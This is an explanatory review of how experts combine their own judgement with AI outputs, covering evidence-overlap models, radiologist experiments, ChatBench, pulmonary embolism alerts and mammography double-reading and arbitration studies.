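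Kong and colleagues use the formulas to work out when an expert who neglects overlap should work with the AI, work alone or leave the decision to the AI. For an expert who is right 80% of the time and gives the AI full weight, the best arrangement depends on the AI's accuracy as follows.

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Up to 93.6% | Above 93.6% |
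| 0.5 | Never | Up to 85.8% | Above 85.8% |
| 0.8 | Below 74.3% | 74.3% to 81.8% | Above 81.8% |

As the human's and the AI's evidence overlap more, the range in which teamwork is the best arrangement shrinks from both ends. In the February version of their paper, Amin and colleagues found that this range disappears at high overlap, so the best arrangement switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone. In the later version, the range disappears only when the human already has all of the AI's evidence.

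When the expert's and the AI's evidence overlap heavily, a better AI can make the team worse. At an overlap of 0.8, replacing an AI that guesses at random with one that is right 65% of the time lowers the expert's accuracy from 80% to 79.4%, because the expert double-counts the shared evidence and gains too little new information to compensate. Halving the expert's trust in the AI would widen the range of AI accuracy in which teamwork helps from 74.3–81.8% to 64.7–81.3%.

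As with the routing rule for fact-checking, leaving the decision to the AI improves accuracy only where people use its answer poorly. The same is true of having people decide without the AI. However, these calculations don't account for the time people spend, and a hospital might automate a task just to save that time.

A more powerful AI may overlap with the expert as much as a weaker one does. If AI systems pick up cues at random from a common pool, an expert who has 60% of the pool will on average already have 60% of the cues any system finds, however many it finds. That share changes only if the AI draws on different kinds of evidence.

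This simple model assumes that evidence is normally distributed and weighed in a fixed way. Its basic form also assumes that half of all answers are "yes" and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Researchers can't count the cues a radiologist uses, so they have to estimate the overlap from people's answers.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the study from Rajpurkar's group in which AI help brought radiologists no average gain. The researchers designed it to find out how radiologists combine evidence. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess past chest X-rays from Stanford using the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert,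 had been trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Its probabilities therefore came from an image the radiologists could also see, while the history was evidence it lacked.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. But 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings show how the AI changed a radiologist's estimate for the same patient.

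Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% of those who answered a later survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its estimates with the radiologists' raised the AUC to 0.88, so using both could improve the result. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the correct answer. The AI also made them about 4% slower. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

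The average combines gains and losses. The radiologists' estimates improved when the AI gave a very low probability that a finding was present, and got worse when it gave a middling one. The AI also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the estimates of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists had given to the AI's evidence and to their own view. On a log-odds scale where 1 is full weight, they gave 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own view. Evidence from the AI that should have multiplied the odds of a finding by nine therefore multiplied them by about 1.8. This underweighting is the main evidence for automation neglect among experts.

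Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI made some estimates worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate than before. Some radiologists must have moved the wrong way or too far, and the best-fitting explanation was that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

For example, suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% chance of the finding, while the AI estimates 30%. The radiologist should probably lower their estimate, because the AI analysed the same shadow and found it less convincing. A radiologist who treated the AI's result as independent evidence would raise their estimate instead, because 30% is well above the usual rate.

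The researchers sorted the radiologists' estimates by how far the AI's result should have moved them relative to how far it would move someone who treated it as independent.

| The correct change, compared with treating the AI as independent | Share of estimates | Effect of the AI on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Same direction, but smaller | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
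| Opposite direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The large gains in a quarter of the estimates and the smaller losses in the rest almost exactly cancel out, which is how a fairly accurate AI could leave the average unchanged. This pattern also led the researchers to conclude that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

### What an expert panel can show

In this experiment, "correct" means agreeing with a panel of five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. Each radiologist assessed every patient using the X-ray and the clinical history. The researchers averaged the radiologists' probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%.

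There was no obvious alternative, because many of these findings have no definitive test. Medical records would give a skewed picture, since doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. In breast screening, by contrast, a biopsy or a later diagnosis eventually settles many cases.

Comparison with a panel of specialists can show whether the AI brings an ordinary radiologist's reading closer to theirs, but not who is right when the panel is wrong. If the AI detected something that all five specialists missed, a radiologist who followed it would be counted as making an error.

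The panel that set the standard had access to the clinical history, so radiologists who also saw it had the same information as the panel. This could make the history look more useful than it would if readings were compared with the patients' true condition. The standard was also harder for the AI to match, because it never had the history, which makes its lead over 78% of the radiologists more notable.

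The main results held up when Agarwal and colleagues changed the threshold, used other participants' assessments as the standard, or kept only the cases where the panel clearly leaned one way. These checks make it unlikely that borderline cases explain the findings, though they do not address errors that radiologists share.

### Too little confidence in the AI, or too much in oneself

People who give the AI's result little weight could distrust the AI or overrate their own evidence. Researchers can't tell which from yes-or-no decisions if the dividing line is at even odds, because weights of 1 on one's own evidence and 0.25 on the AI's always lead to the same answer as weights of 4 and 1. They also need people's stated probabilities, which are more extreme when people are overconfident.

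In the radiology experiment, radiologists put a weight of slightly less than 1 on their own view and a far lower weight on the AI, which suggests they gave the AI too little credit. However, in the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, which shares two authors with the radiology study, participants responded about as strongly to the AI's probabilities as they should have, but far too strongly to their own impressions. The researchers attribute almost all of the under-response to the AI to this overconfidence. At least 7.7% of the wrong answers came from errors in combining the evidence.

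The two groups may differ, since radiologists have years of training on chest X-rays and the fact-checkers were members of the public. The measurements also differ, because the radiology study took each radiologist's stated probability as the starting point, so any overconfidence already in that figure would not appear as extra weight. However, the researchers got similar results after adjusting the stated probabilities to match how often findings were present, which counts against this second explanation.

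A third experiment suggests that both causes operate. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, and participants' first judgements were right 61% of the time. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher gave its prediction about 3.4 points more weight, on a scale where 100 means adopting it fully. Those who were ten points more confident in themselves gave it 2.8 points less.

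The experiment also casts doubt on log-odds weights as a description of how people think. Participants who were nearly certain moved most when the AI contradicted them, whereas a log-odds rule predicts that they would hardly move. Across the 60,252 revisions, the log-odds rule captured 42% of the predictable variation, and rival rules captured more than 90%. Under one of these rival rules, people keep their estimate if it already fits the AI's recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards one that does. A weight such as 0.26 may therefore usefully summarise a group's behaviour without describing what any individual does. However, the rival rules did better in an experiment where the AI gave only a verbal verdict, whereas the radiologists saw probabilities.

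If overconfidence is part of the problem, experts who judge their own accuracy well should gain more from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) tested this with the data from the 227 radiologists, using 15 findings instead of two. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely improved more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of calibration. This is only an association, and it was not statistically significant with a more detailed measure of calibration.

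### Following an AI that is wrong

Some studies seem to show the opposite of automation neglect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 63% of a set of cases correctly on their own but only 53% when they saw an inaccurate AI prediction. When the system withheld low-confidence predictions, they got 62% right, but withholding predictions also increased the number of missed diagnoses.

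A fall of ten points on such cases doesn't prove that the clinicians trusted the AI too much. Someone who gave a useful AI the right weight would also do worse on the cases where it was wrong, and would make up for it on the others. A person can even give the AI too little weight overall and still accept some of its errors.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* comes closer to showing automation bias. In five experiments, people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong. When they had no financial incentive to be accurate, they became much more confident and much less accurate. Paying them for accuracy partly restored their caution, which suggests that they could still judge for themselves but often didn't. The radiology experiment could not have detected this effect because its experts had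 to give a probability for every case.

### Answering exam questions with a chatbot

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

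AI help raised the workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, a gain of 21 points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated evidence overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |

With GPT-4o, workers did much better than before but still worse than the AI alone. With Llama, the team and the AI did not clearly differ. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. With so little overlap, double counting does very little harm, so ChatBench is a good test of trust but a poor test of correlation neglect.

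The estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. That level of trust would be nearly perfect in the worked example above at an overlap of 0.8, but the overlap here was much lower. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, workers adopted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right adopted it 92% of the time, and would have raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. For Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes.

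The estimate of trust may exaggerate the workers' error. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by running each question up to 50 times and counting how often the AI got it right. The workers saw only the response in front of them, so some of what looks like distrust may have been a reasonable reaction to not knowing how reliable the AI was on that question.

Results like these help to explain why a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering many tasks and systems, found that human-AI teams performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The ChatBench workers with GPT-4o would count as a failure by that standard, even though the AI helped them a great deal. The later studies leave the average intact but change what a designer can do about it. They separate cases in which the AI adds little new evidence from those in which people fail to use what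 it adds, and they show that one group of experts can gain on some cases and lose on others.

### Lung scans in ordinary practice

Experiments can't show how experts treat an AI after years of working with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows an American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024, including 62,915 after the AI was introduced. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an alert with the suspicious area marked. Most radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived.

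The radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of the scans where it found a clot and 97% of those where it did not. The researchers take this to mean that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily. The counts give a different impression. For every 10,000 scans in the AI period, the results were roughly these:

| | AI found a clot | AI found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot | 890 | 160 |
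| Radiologist diagnosed no clot | 170 | 8,780 |

The radiologists overruled the AI about equally often in each direction. The percentages differ mainly because clots are uncommon, so the 160 disagreements are a small share of a very large group.

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only about 12%. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, which would correct automation neglect. They may also have stopped checking so carefully, or worried about being blamed for dismissing an alert that proved correct.

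The study can't show which of these explanations is correct because it measures agreement, not accuracy. The right rejection rate depends on how many alerts are false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a review in which AI averaged 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. If one patient in ten had a clot, an AI with those averages would flag about 21% of scans, and more than half of its alerts would be false. The AI in this study flagged 10.7% of scans, so it must have been more specific, but nobody knows exactly how many of its alerts were false.

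Follow-up scans give only a hint of whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected the AI's alert, both the radiologist and the AI found a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, neither found one on the second scan in 54% of cases. These groups are small and unusual, since only 3.8% of all patients had a second scan within 30 days. A clot might also have formed or dissolved between scans.

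Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others almost none, and years of experience did not clearly predict who agreed with it. Those who looked at the AI's marked image in about a quarter of alerts agreed with it most often, at 91%. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely looked and among those who looked most often. These two groups may have disagreed with the AI equally often for different reasons, since those who rarely looked may have been ignoring it and those who looked most often may have been checking it closely.

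### Giving the expert something new

Telling people how accurate an AI is may not be enough to improve how they use it. Kovach and colleagues gave about half of their participants the AI's accuracy and its error rates for each answer, but these participants revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. Participants already had roughly correct beliefs about the AI's average accuracy, but they lacked a way to tell how much the AI's answer added to what they had seen in a particular photograph.

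In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers on these experiments suggested two remedies. One is to train people to reason better with probabilities and several pieces of information, which the researcher called hard. The other is to train the AI to focus on what people are not already looking at, so that its evidence is independent of theirs by design and adding the log-odds becomes correct.

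In the MIT model, the second remedy can help more than a more accurate AI. An expert who is right 80% of the time and adds the AI's log-odds to their own would reach 82.3% with an AI that is right only 65% of the time but shares none of their evidence. With an AI that is right 70% of the time and has an overlap of 0.8, the same expert reaches 79.5%, and even ideal weighting would give only 80.2%. A hospital that chose between these systems by their standalone performance would therefore buy the one that helps the expert less.

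## Settling disagreements between independent readings

An expert who sees the AI's result while still forming an opinion may count shared evidence twice or give new evidence too little weight. A screening service can postpone this problem by keeping the human and AI readings separate until both are complete. It must then decide what to do when only one reading supports recalling a woman.

### Recall by either reader or by both

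The simplest rules need no further review. A service can recall a woman if either reader says so, or only if both do. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the two readers' sensitivities and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> their specificities. If their errors are independent, recall by either reader gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>), specificity = *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>,

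and recall only by both gives

sensitivity = *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>, specificity = 1 − (1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *c*<sub>2</sub>).

Real errors are correlated, because a faint cancer is hard for any reader to see and the same harmless lump can fool several of them. If ρ is the correlation between the readers' decisions about women with cancer, the chance that both recall such a woman is *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + *k*, where

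*k* = ρ√(*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)*s*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)).

Correlation between the readings raises the sensitivity of the "both" rule by *k* and lowers that of the "either" rule by the same amount. Among women without cancer, correlation raises the specificity of the "either" rule and lowers that of the "both" rule.

Here are the results for the 10,000 women in the earlier example, with two readers who each have 75% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

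| Rule | Cancers found (of 80) | Healthy women recalled (of 9,920) |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60 | 298 |
| Either, independent errors | 75 | 586 |
| Either, correlation of 0.4 | 69 | 471 |
| Both, correlation of 0.4 | 51 | 124 |
| Both, independent errors | 45 | 9 |

The more correlated the two readings are, the closer both rules come to the results of a single reader. The "either" rule can lead to many more recalls. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a German simulation in which a flag from the AI or from one radiologist was enough for a recall. Recalls rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.4%, and the number of cancers found stayed the same.

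Arbitration is a compromise between the two rules. If reviewers see only the disagreements, and recall a share *a* of the women with cancer among them, the final sensitivity is

*S*<sub>both</sub> + *a*(*S*<sub>either</sub> − *S*<sub>both</sub>).

If their errors are independent, the readers in the example disagree about 30 women with cancer and 577 without. Reviewers who recalled 24 of the 30 and 87 of the 577 would bring the totals to 69 cancers found and 96 false recalls, which is better than a single reader on both counts. Even if they recalled all 30, the total would be only 75, and a cancer that only one reader flags is found only if the reviewers accept that reader's judgement.

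A study at a German screening unit allows a rough check of the assumption that readers make errors independently. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two of ten radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms, and the AI software Transpara served as a separate third reader. The average radiologist flagged 76.5% of the cancers and the AI flagged 88.7%. If their errors were independent, a radiologist and the AI would together have flagged 97.3%, but they flagged 96.5%. Two radiologists would have flagged 94.5%, but they flagged 91.3%. All these figures are too high because the study could count only cancers that at least one of the three readers had flagged.

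The false alarms are more informative because there were far more of them. Subtracting the published totals shows that two radiologists shared about 300 false alarms, compared with about 42 expected by chance. A radiologist and the AI shared about 180, compared with 59 expected by chance. The AI was therefore a more independent second reader than another radiologist would have been. But readers who are more independent disagree more often, and someone has to settle those disagreements.

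### The London arbitration study

Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate in a study of AI as a second reader, whereas most earlier studies guessed how arbitration would turn out. They recruited 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers. The 22 participants had 3 to 36 years' experience, and only one had used AI before. Each watched a ten-minute video about the system and studied 100 examples showing the AI's decision and the true outcome.

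The arbitrating readers worked in pairs, in batches of ten cases. They looked at the current and earlier mammograms before seeing the previous opinions, which were the two original readers' notes in the human pathway, and the first reader's notes and the images with the AI's boxes in the AI pathway. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

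Replacing the second reader halved initial human readings for the 45,602 women, from 91,204 to 45,602. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the other, where human readers already sent many more cases to review. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On the same assumption, these counts give a reduction of about 34%.

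Final accuracy hardly changed with AI. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without it. But the process that led to these results was very different. In the table below, "before" means that at least one of the two readers wanted a recall.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
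| Sensitivity, cancers found at screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Of the 371 women who had an interval cancer or a cancer found at the next round, at least one reader had flagged 124 in the AI pathway and 51 in the human pathway before arbitration. After arbitration, 31 and 21 were still flagged. This reduced the AI pathway's lead from 73 women to ten, and Warren and colleagues concluded that using AI had not led to earlier detection.

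The reviewers overruled the AI's recall of 93 women with cancer, along with 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. Accepting all 2,400 recalls would have meant about 25 false recalls for each woman with cancer, compared with four or five in ordinary screening. Scepticism was therefore reasonable as a general policy, but the reviewers had difficulty telling the 93 women with cancer from the other 2,307.

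### Why reviewers overruled correct recalls

Misplaced marks explain much of why reviewers dismissed the AI's findings in women who had cancer. Specialists had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these the AI had marked other areas instead of the cancer. Reviewers who dismissed those marks judged the marked areas correctly. In another four women, who had more than one cancer, the AI had marked one and missed another.

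Extra marks, which could distract reviewers from a correct one, are a weaker explanation for the overruled cases. These cases averaged 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and 20 of the 84 women had both a correct box and a false one. But any case in which the AI marked only the wrong place has at least one false box, so the high average partly repeats the finding about misplaced marks. In 24 women, the AI marked only the cancer, and the reviewers still overruled it.

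Earlier images probably influenced some of those decisions. About 75% of the 93 women had them, compared with 50.5% of all women arbitrated in the AI pathway. Reviewers can reasonably clear a spot that looks the same as it did three years ago, and they knew that the AI had not made this comparison. Among cases with earlier images, reviewers reported that the images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases and 60.0% of all arbitrated cases, so the comparison seems to have affected decisions only slightly more often in the cases they got wrong.

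Trust in the system was low. Of the 21 reviewers who answered a survey, 15 "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits. Reviewers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% overall, but this is unsurprising because they had just rejected those assessments.

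The human pathway offers a better test of whether reviewers distrusted the AI. Arbitration there dismissed 30 of the 51 later cancers that a human reader had flagged (59%), compared with 93 of 124 in the AI pathway (75%). Distrust of the AI can explain at most that 16-point difference, and misplaced boxes probably explain some of it. The main reason for the dismissals seems to be that the cancers were so faint that reviewers often dismissed them whether a human or the AI had flagged them. The reviewers also had little reason to expect cancer, since 8,148 of the 8,732 cases they arbitrated were negative.

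### Reviewing what only the AI flagged

GEMINI, an evaluation in the Aberdeen area by de Vries and colleagues, used AI as an extra check after the human readers had finished. Two readers judged the mammograms of 10,889 women, and when they disagreed, a third decided. None of them saw the AI's results. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the suspicious areas outlined.

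The senior readers reviewed 12.4% of the women in this way, which led to the 55 extra recalls and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 from routine screening. Seven of the 11 were invasive. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same rate as for the service's usual recalls. Arbitration had already cleared four of the 11 women before anyone saw the AI's outlines. The outlines may have changed those decisions, although the senior readers also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes.

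| Length of review | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If each review lasted the midpoint of its time band, the reviews took about 12 hours in total. With two or three people at each review, that is 24 to 35 hours of senior readers' time, or two to three hours for each extra cancer. It is not yet known whether the quick dismissals were also accurate, because interval cancers take three years to appear, so GEMINI has no figure yet to compare with the 93 wrongly overruled recalls in London.

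The researchers also used the AI's stored results to simulate ways of saving work. They assessed 17 workflows in total, all specified in advance. These are some of the results, compared with routine double reading.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra check (used live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both clear the woman | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
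| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Extra check, with AI replacing the second reader if both clear the woman (main workflow) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The main workflow keeps recalls level. The extra check adds some recalls, but about as many are avoided because no second human looks at other women's images and raises a false alarm. Three variants with other thresholds found 8.5% to 9.4% more cancers with 2.9% to 5.6% fewer recalls and 33% to 36% fewer human readings, but they missed some cancers that the main workflow found.

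The 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each extra flag. The saving falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. GEMINI used two or three, so the lower figures match its actual practice. The simulations also assume that first readers would work just as carefully after learning that the second reader was often a machine.

### Whose flags panels accept

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit read each mammogram independently. A consensus panel discussed every case that any of the three flagged. Among 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI found 261, and all three readers together found 269, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

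In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later compared the panel's decisions by who had flagged the woman. The panel recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI.

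The study by Lehnen and colleagues allows the same comparison, again by subtracting published totals. In the table, "humans only" means that one or both radiologists flagged the examination and the AI did not.

| Study | Who flagged | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Humans only | 2,487 | 623 (25%) | 18 (2.9%) |
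| Lehnen and colleagues | AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Humans only | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 (3.1%) |
| GEMINI | AI only | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 (20%) |

In both ScreenTrustCAD and the German study, the panel was much more likely to recall a woman when a radiologist had flagged her examination than when the AI had. Yet for every 1,000 examinations flagged, the AI's flags led to the detection of more cancers than the radiologists' in ScreenTrustCAD (10 against 7) and nearly as many in the German study (11.6 against 12.5). This looks like automation neglect by a group. It also fits the earlier finding in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* that second readers correct a wrong opinion more often when it comes from an AI.

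Another explanation is that images flagged only by AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, as the ScreenTrustCAD researchers acknowledge, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* A panel will recall a woman only if it can see the signs or is willing to trust the AI's flag. If most of the AI's flags are plainly harmless and a few are plainly cancer, a panel applying one fair standard would also recall few women and find cancer in many of those it recalled. Counting the cancers that later appear among the women whose flags the panel dismissed would settle the matter.

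The figures for human flags may be more worrying. In ScreenTrustCAD, the panel recalled 57.2% of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and only nine of those 360 women had cancer. The panel seems to have given little weight to the AI's negative result, which is also evidence. Letting a negative result overrule a recall would be risky, though. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested using AI scores to cancel recalls that humans had already decided on. At the lowest threshold, this would have prevented 30% of the false recalls but reduced sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%.

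Adding the AI as a third reader in Germany raised the number of cancers found by 9.5%, from 105 to 115. The panel had 61% more cases to discuss and recalled 22% more women. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that tends to grow slowly, so finding them early may bring less benefit than the count suggests. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, four of them "triple-negative", an aggressive type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about removing a human reader based only on the total number of cancers found.

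Since 2023, the Stockholm hospital has had one radiologist and the AI read its screening mammograms, instead of two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that the share of examinations flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5% and reading time fell by 36%. It also reports that detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, but the counts published beside those rates show almost no change: 93 cancers in 16,217 examinations is 5.7 per 1,000, and 154 in 26,629 is 5.8. The fall in recalls is better supported, though a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes.

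### Which reader to replace

"Replacing the second reader" can mean quite different things in different services. In southern Denmark, second readers were generally more experienced and more accurate than first readers. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) used 249,402 past screenings to simulate replacing the first reader with AI and, separately, the second. They also simulated having the AI clear the screenings with the lowest scores and recall those with the highest, while two radiologists read the half in between.

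| AI's role | Human readings | Cancers found per 1,000 | Change in arbitration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.03 | – |
| Replaces the first reader | −48.8% | 6.09 | +0.99 points |
| Replaces the second reader | −48.7% | 5.91 | +1.22 points |
| Decides the lowest and highest scores | −49.7% | 6.14 | −0.88 points |

Screening with AI in place of the more experienced reader would have missed about 30 more cancers than ordinary screening did, while replacing the less experienced reader made no clear difference to accuracy. A service could therefore miss cancers by replacing the wrong reader, even with a good system and a sensible threshold. It would also have to consider how junior readers will become experienced, because those replaced by AI would get less practice.

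When the AI in the simulation disagreed with a human and no original arbitration existed, the researchers generated a decision with the same average accuracy as the service's real arbitrators. The London and Stockholm results suggest that this assumption overstates how often arbitrators would accept the AI's extra finds, because reviewers dismiss those more often than they dismiss colleagues' finds.

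Other simulations err in the opposite direction. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which covers 275,900 cases, estimates that AI would raise the arbitration rate from 3.3% to 12.3% and cut the human workload by 30% to 45%. According to Elhakim and colleagues, studies of this kind used the original second reader's decision where an arbitration was missing. If both original readers had cleared the woman, that decision is always "no recall", so the AI can't add any cancers that both of them missed, even if a real panel would have recalled her.

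### Possible remedies

One proposal is to recall women without arbitration when the AI's score is very high. The Danish simulation supports this, since the workflow with direct recall found the most cancers without raising the recall rate. However, a simulation counts an interval cancer as found if the AI would have recalled the woman, even though doctors examining her at the time might have found nothing. Direct recall may also leave out the cases that most need help. The Danish threshold was about 95 out of 100, but AuntMinnie shows two cancers that only the AI had flagged in ScreenTrustCAD, with scores of 73 and 54 from an earlier version of the same product. These two examples are weak evidence that some of the AI's most useful finds have middling scores.

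MASAI used a milder version, in which radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless they saw an obvious false positive. The radiologists still made the decision, but recall was the default.

Showing a confidence value for each mark could help reviewers separate strong flags from weak ones, which they could not do with the London system's identical boxes. The German panel knew the AI's scores and accepted more of its flags than the panels in Stockholm and Aberdeen, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the scores. Evidence from other tasks is encouraging. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which radiologists handled a language model's suggestions better when the model's confidence was higher.

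Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports on a mammography system that shows how reliable its own reading is. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. In ordinary screening, declaring every woman cancer-free would give a negative predictive value above 99%, so the test must have included an unusually large share of cancers. Neither figure measures whether a panel would decide better with the reliability information.

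Giving the AI earlier images would probably save the most work. In GEMINI, senior readers dismissed about 690 flags because the area had not changed notably, and a system that compared the images itself might not have raised many of them. But the AI could also learn the reviewers' mistakes. Three quarters of the women with cancer whom the London reviewers wrongly cleared had earlier images, and some of those cancers may have looked stable. Developers would need to train such a system on what later happened to the women, including those the reviewers had cleared.

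Lehnen and colleagues instead looked at whether the panel could skip some types of abnormality. They found no cancers among cases that the AI had sent to the panel only for calcium deposits with a score below 75, which fits the London reviewers' complaint. Dropping those cases and adding masses with slightly lower scores would have raised the AI's sensitivity from 88.7% to 93.0%, but it would also have increased the AI's referrals from 1,223 to 1,759. The researchers chose this rule after seeing the results.

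The London reviewers suggested feedback on how cases turned out, but no trial described here has tested it at arbitration. A service soon learns whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a cancer that reviewers dismissed may not appear for up to three years. In London, reviewers dismissed about one cancer for every 57 arbitrations in the AI pathway. Reviewers who received every outcome would therefore mostly learn that they had been right to overrule the AI, which could make them dismiss its flags even faster. Feedback would be more useful if it grouped the missed cancers and showed where the AI had drawn its boxes. A short course of examples is evidently not enough, since the reviewers had gone through 100 cases with known outcomes before the study began.

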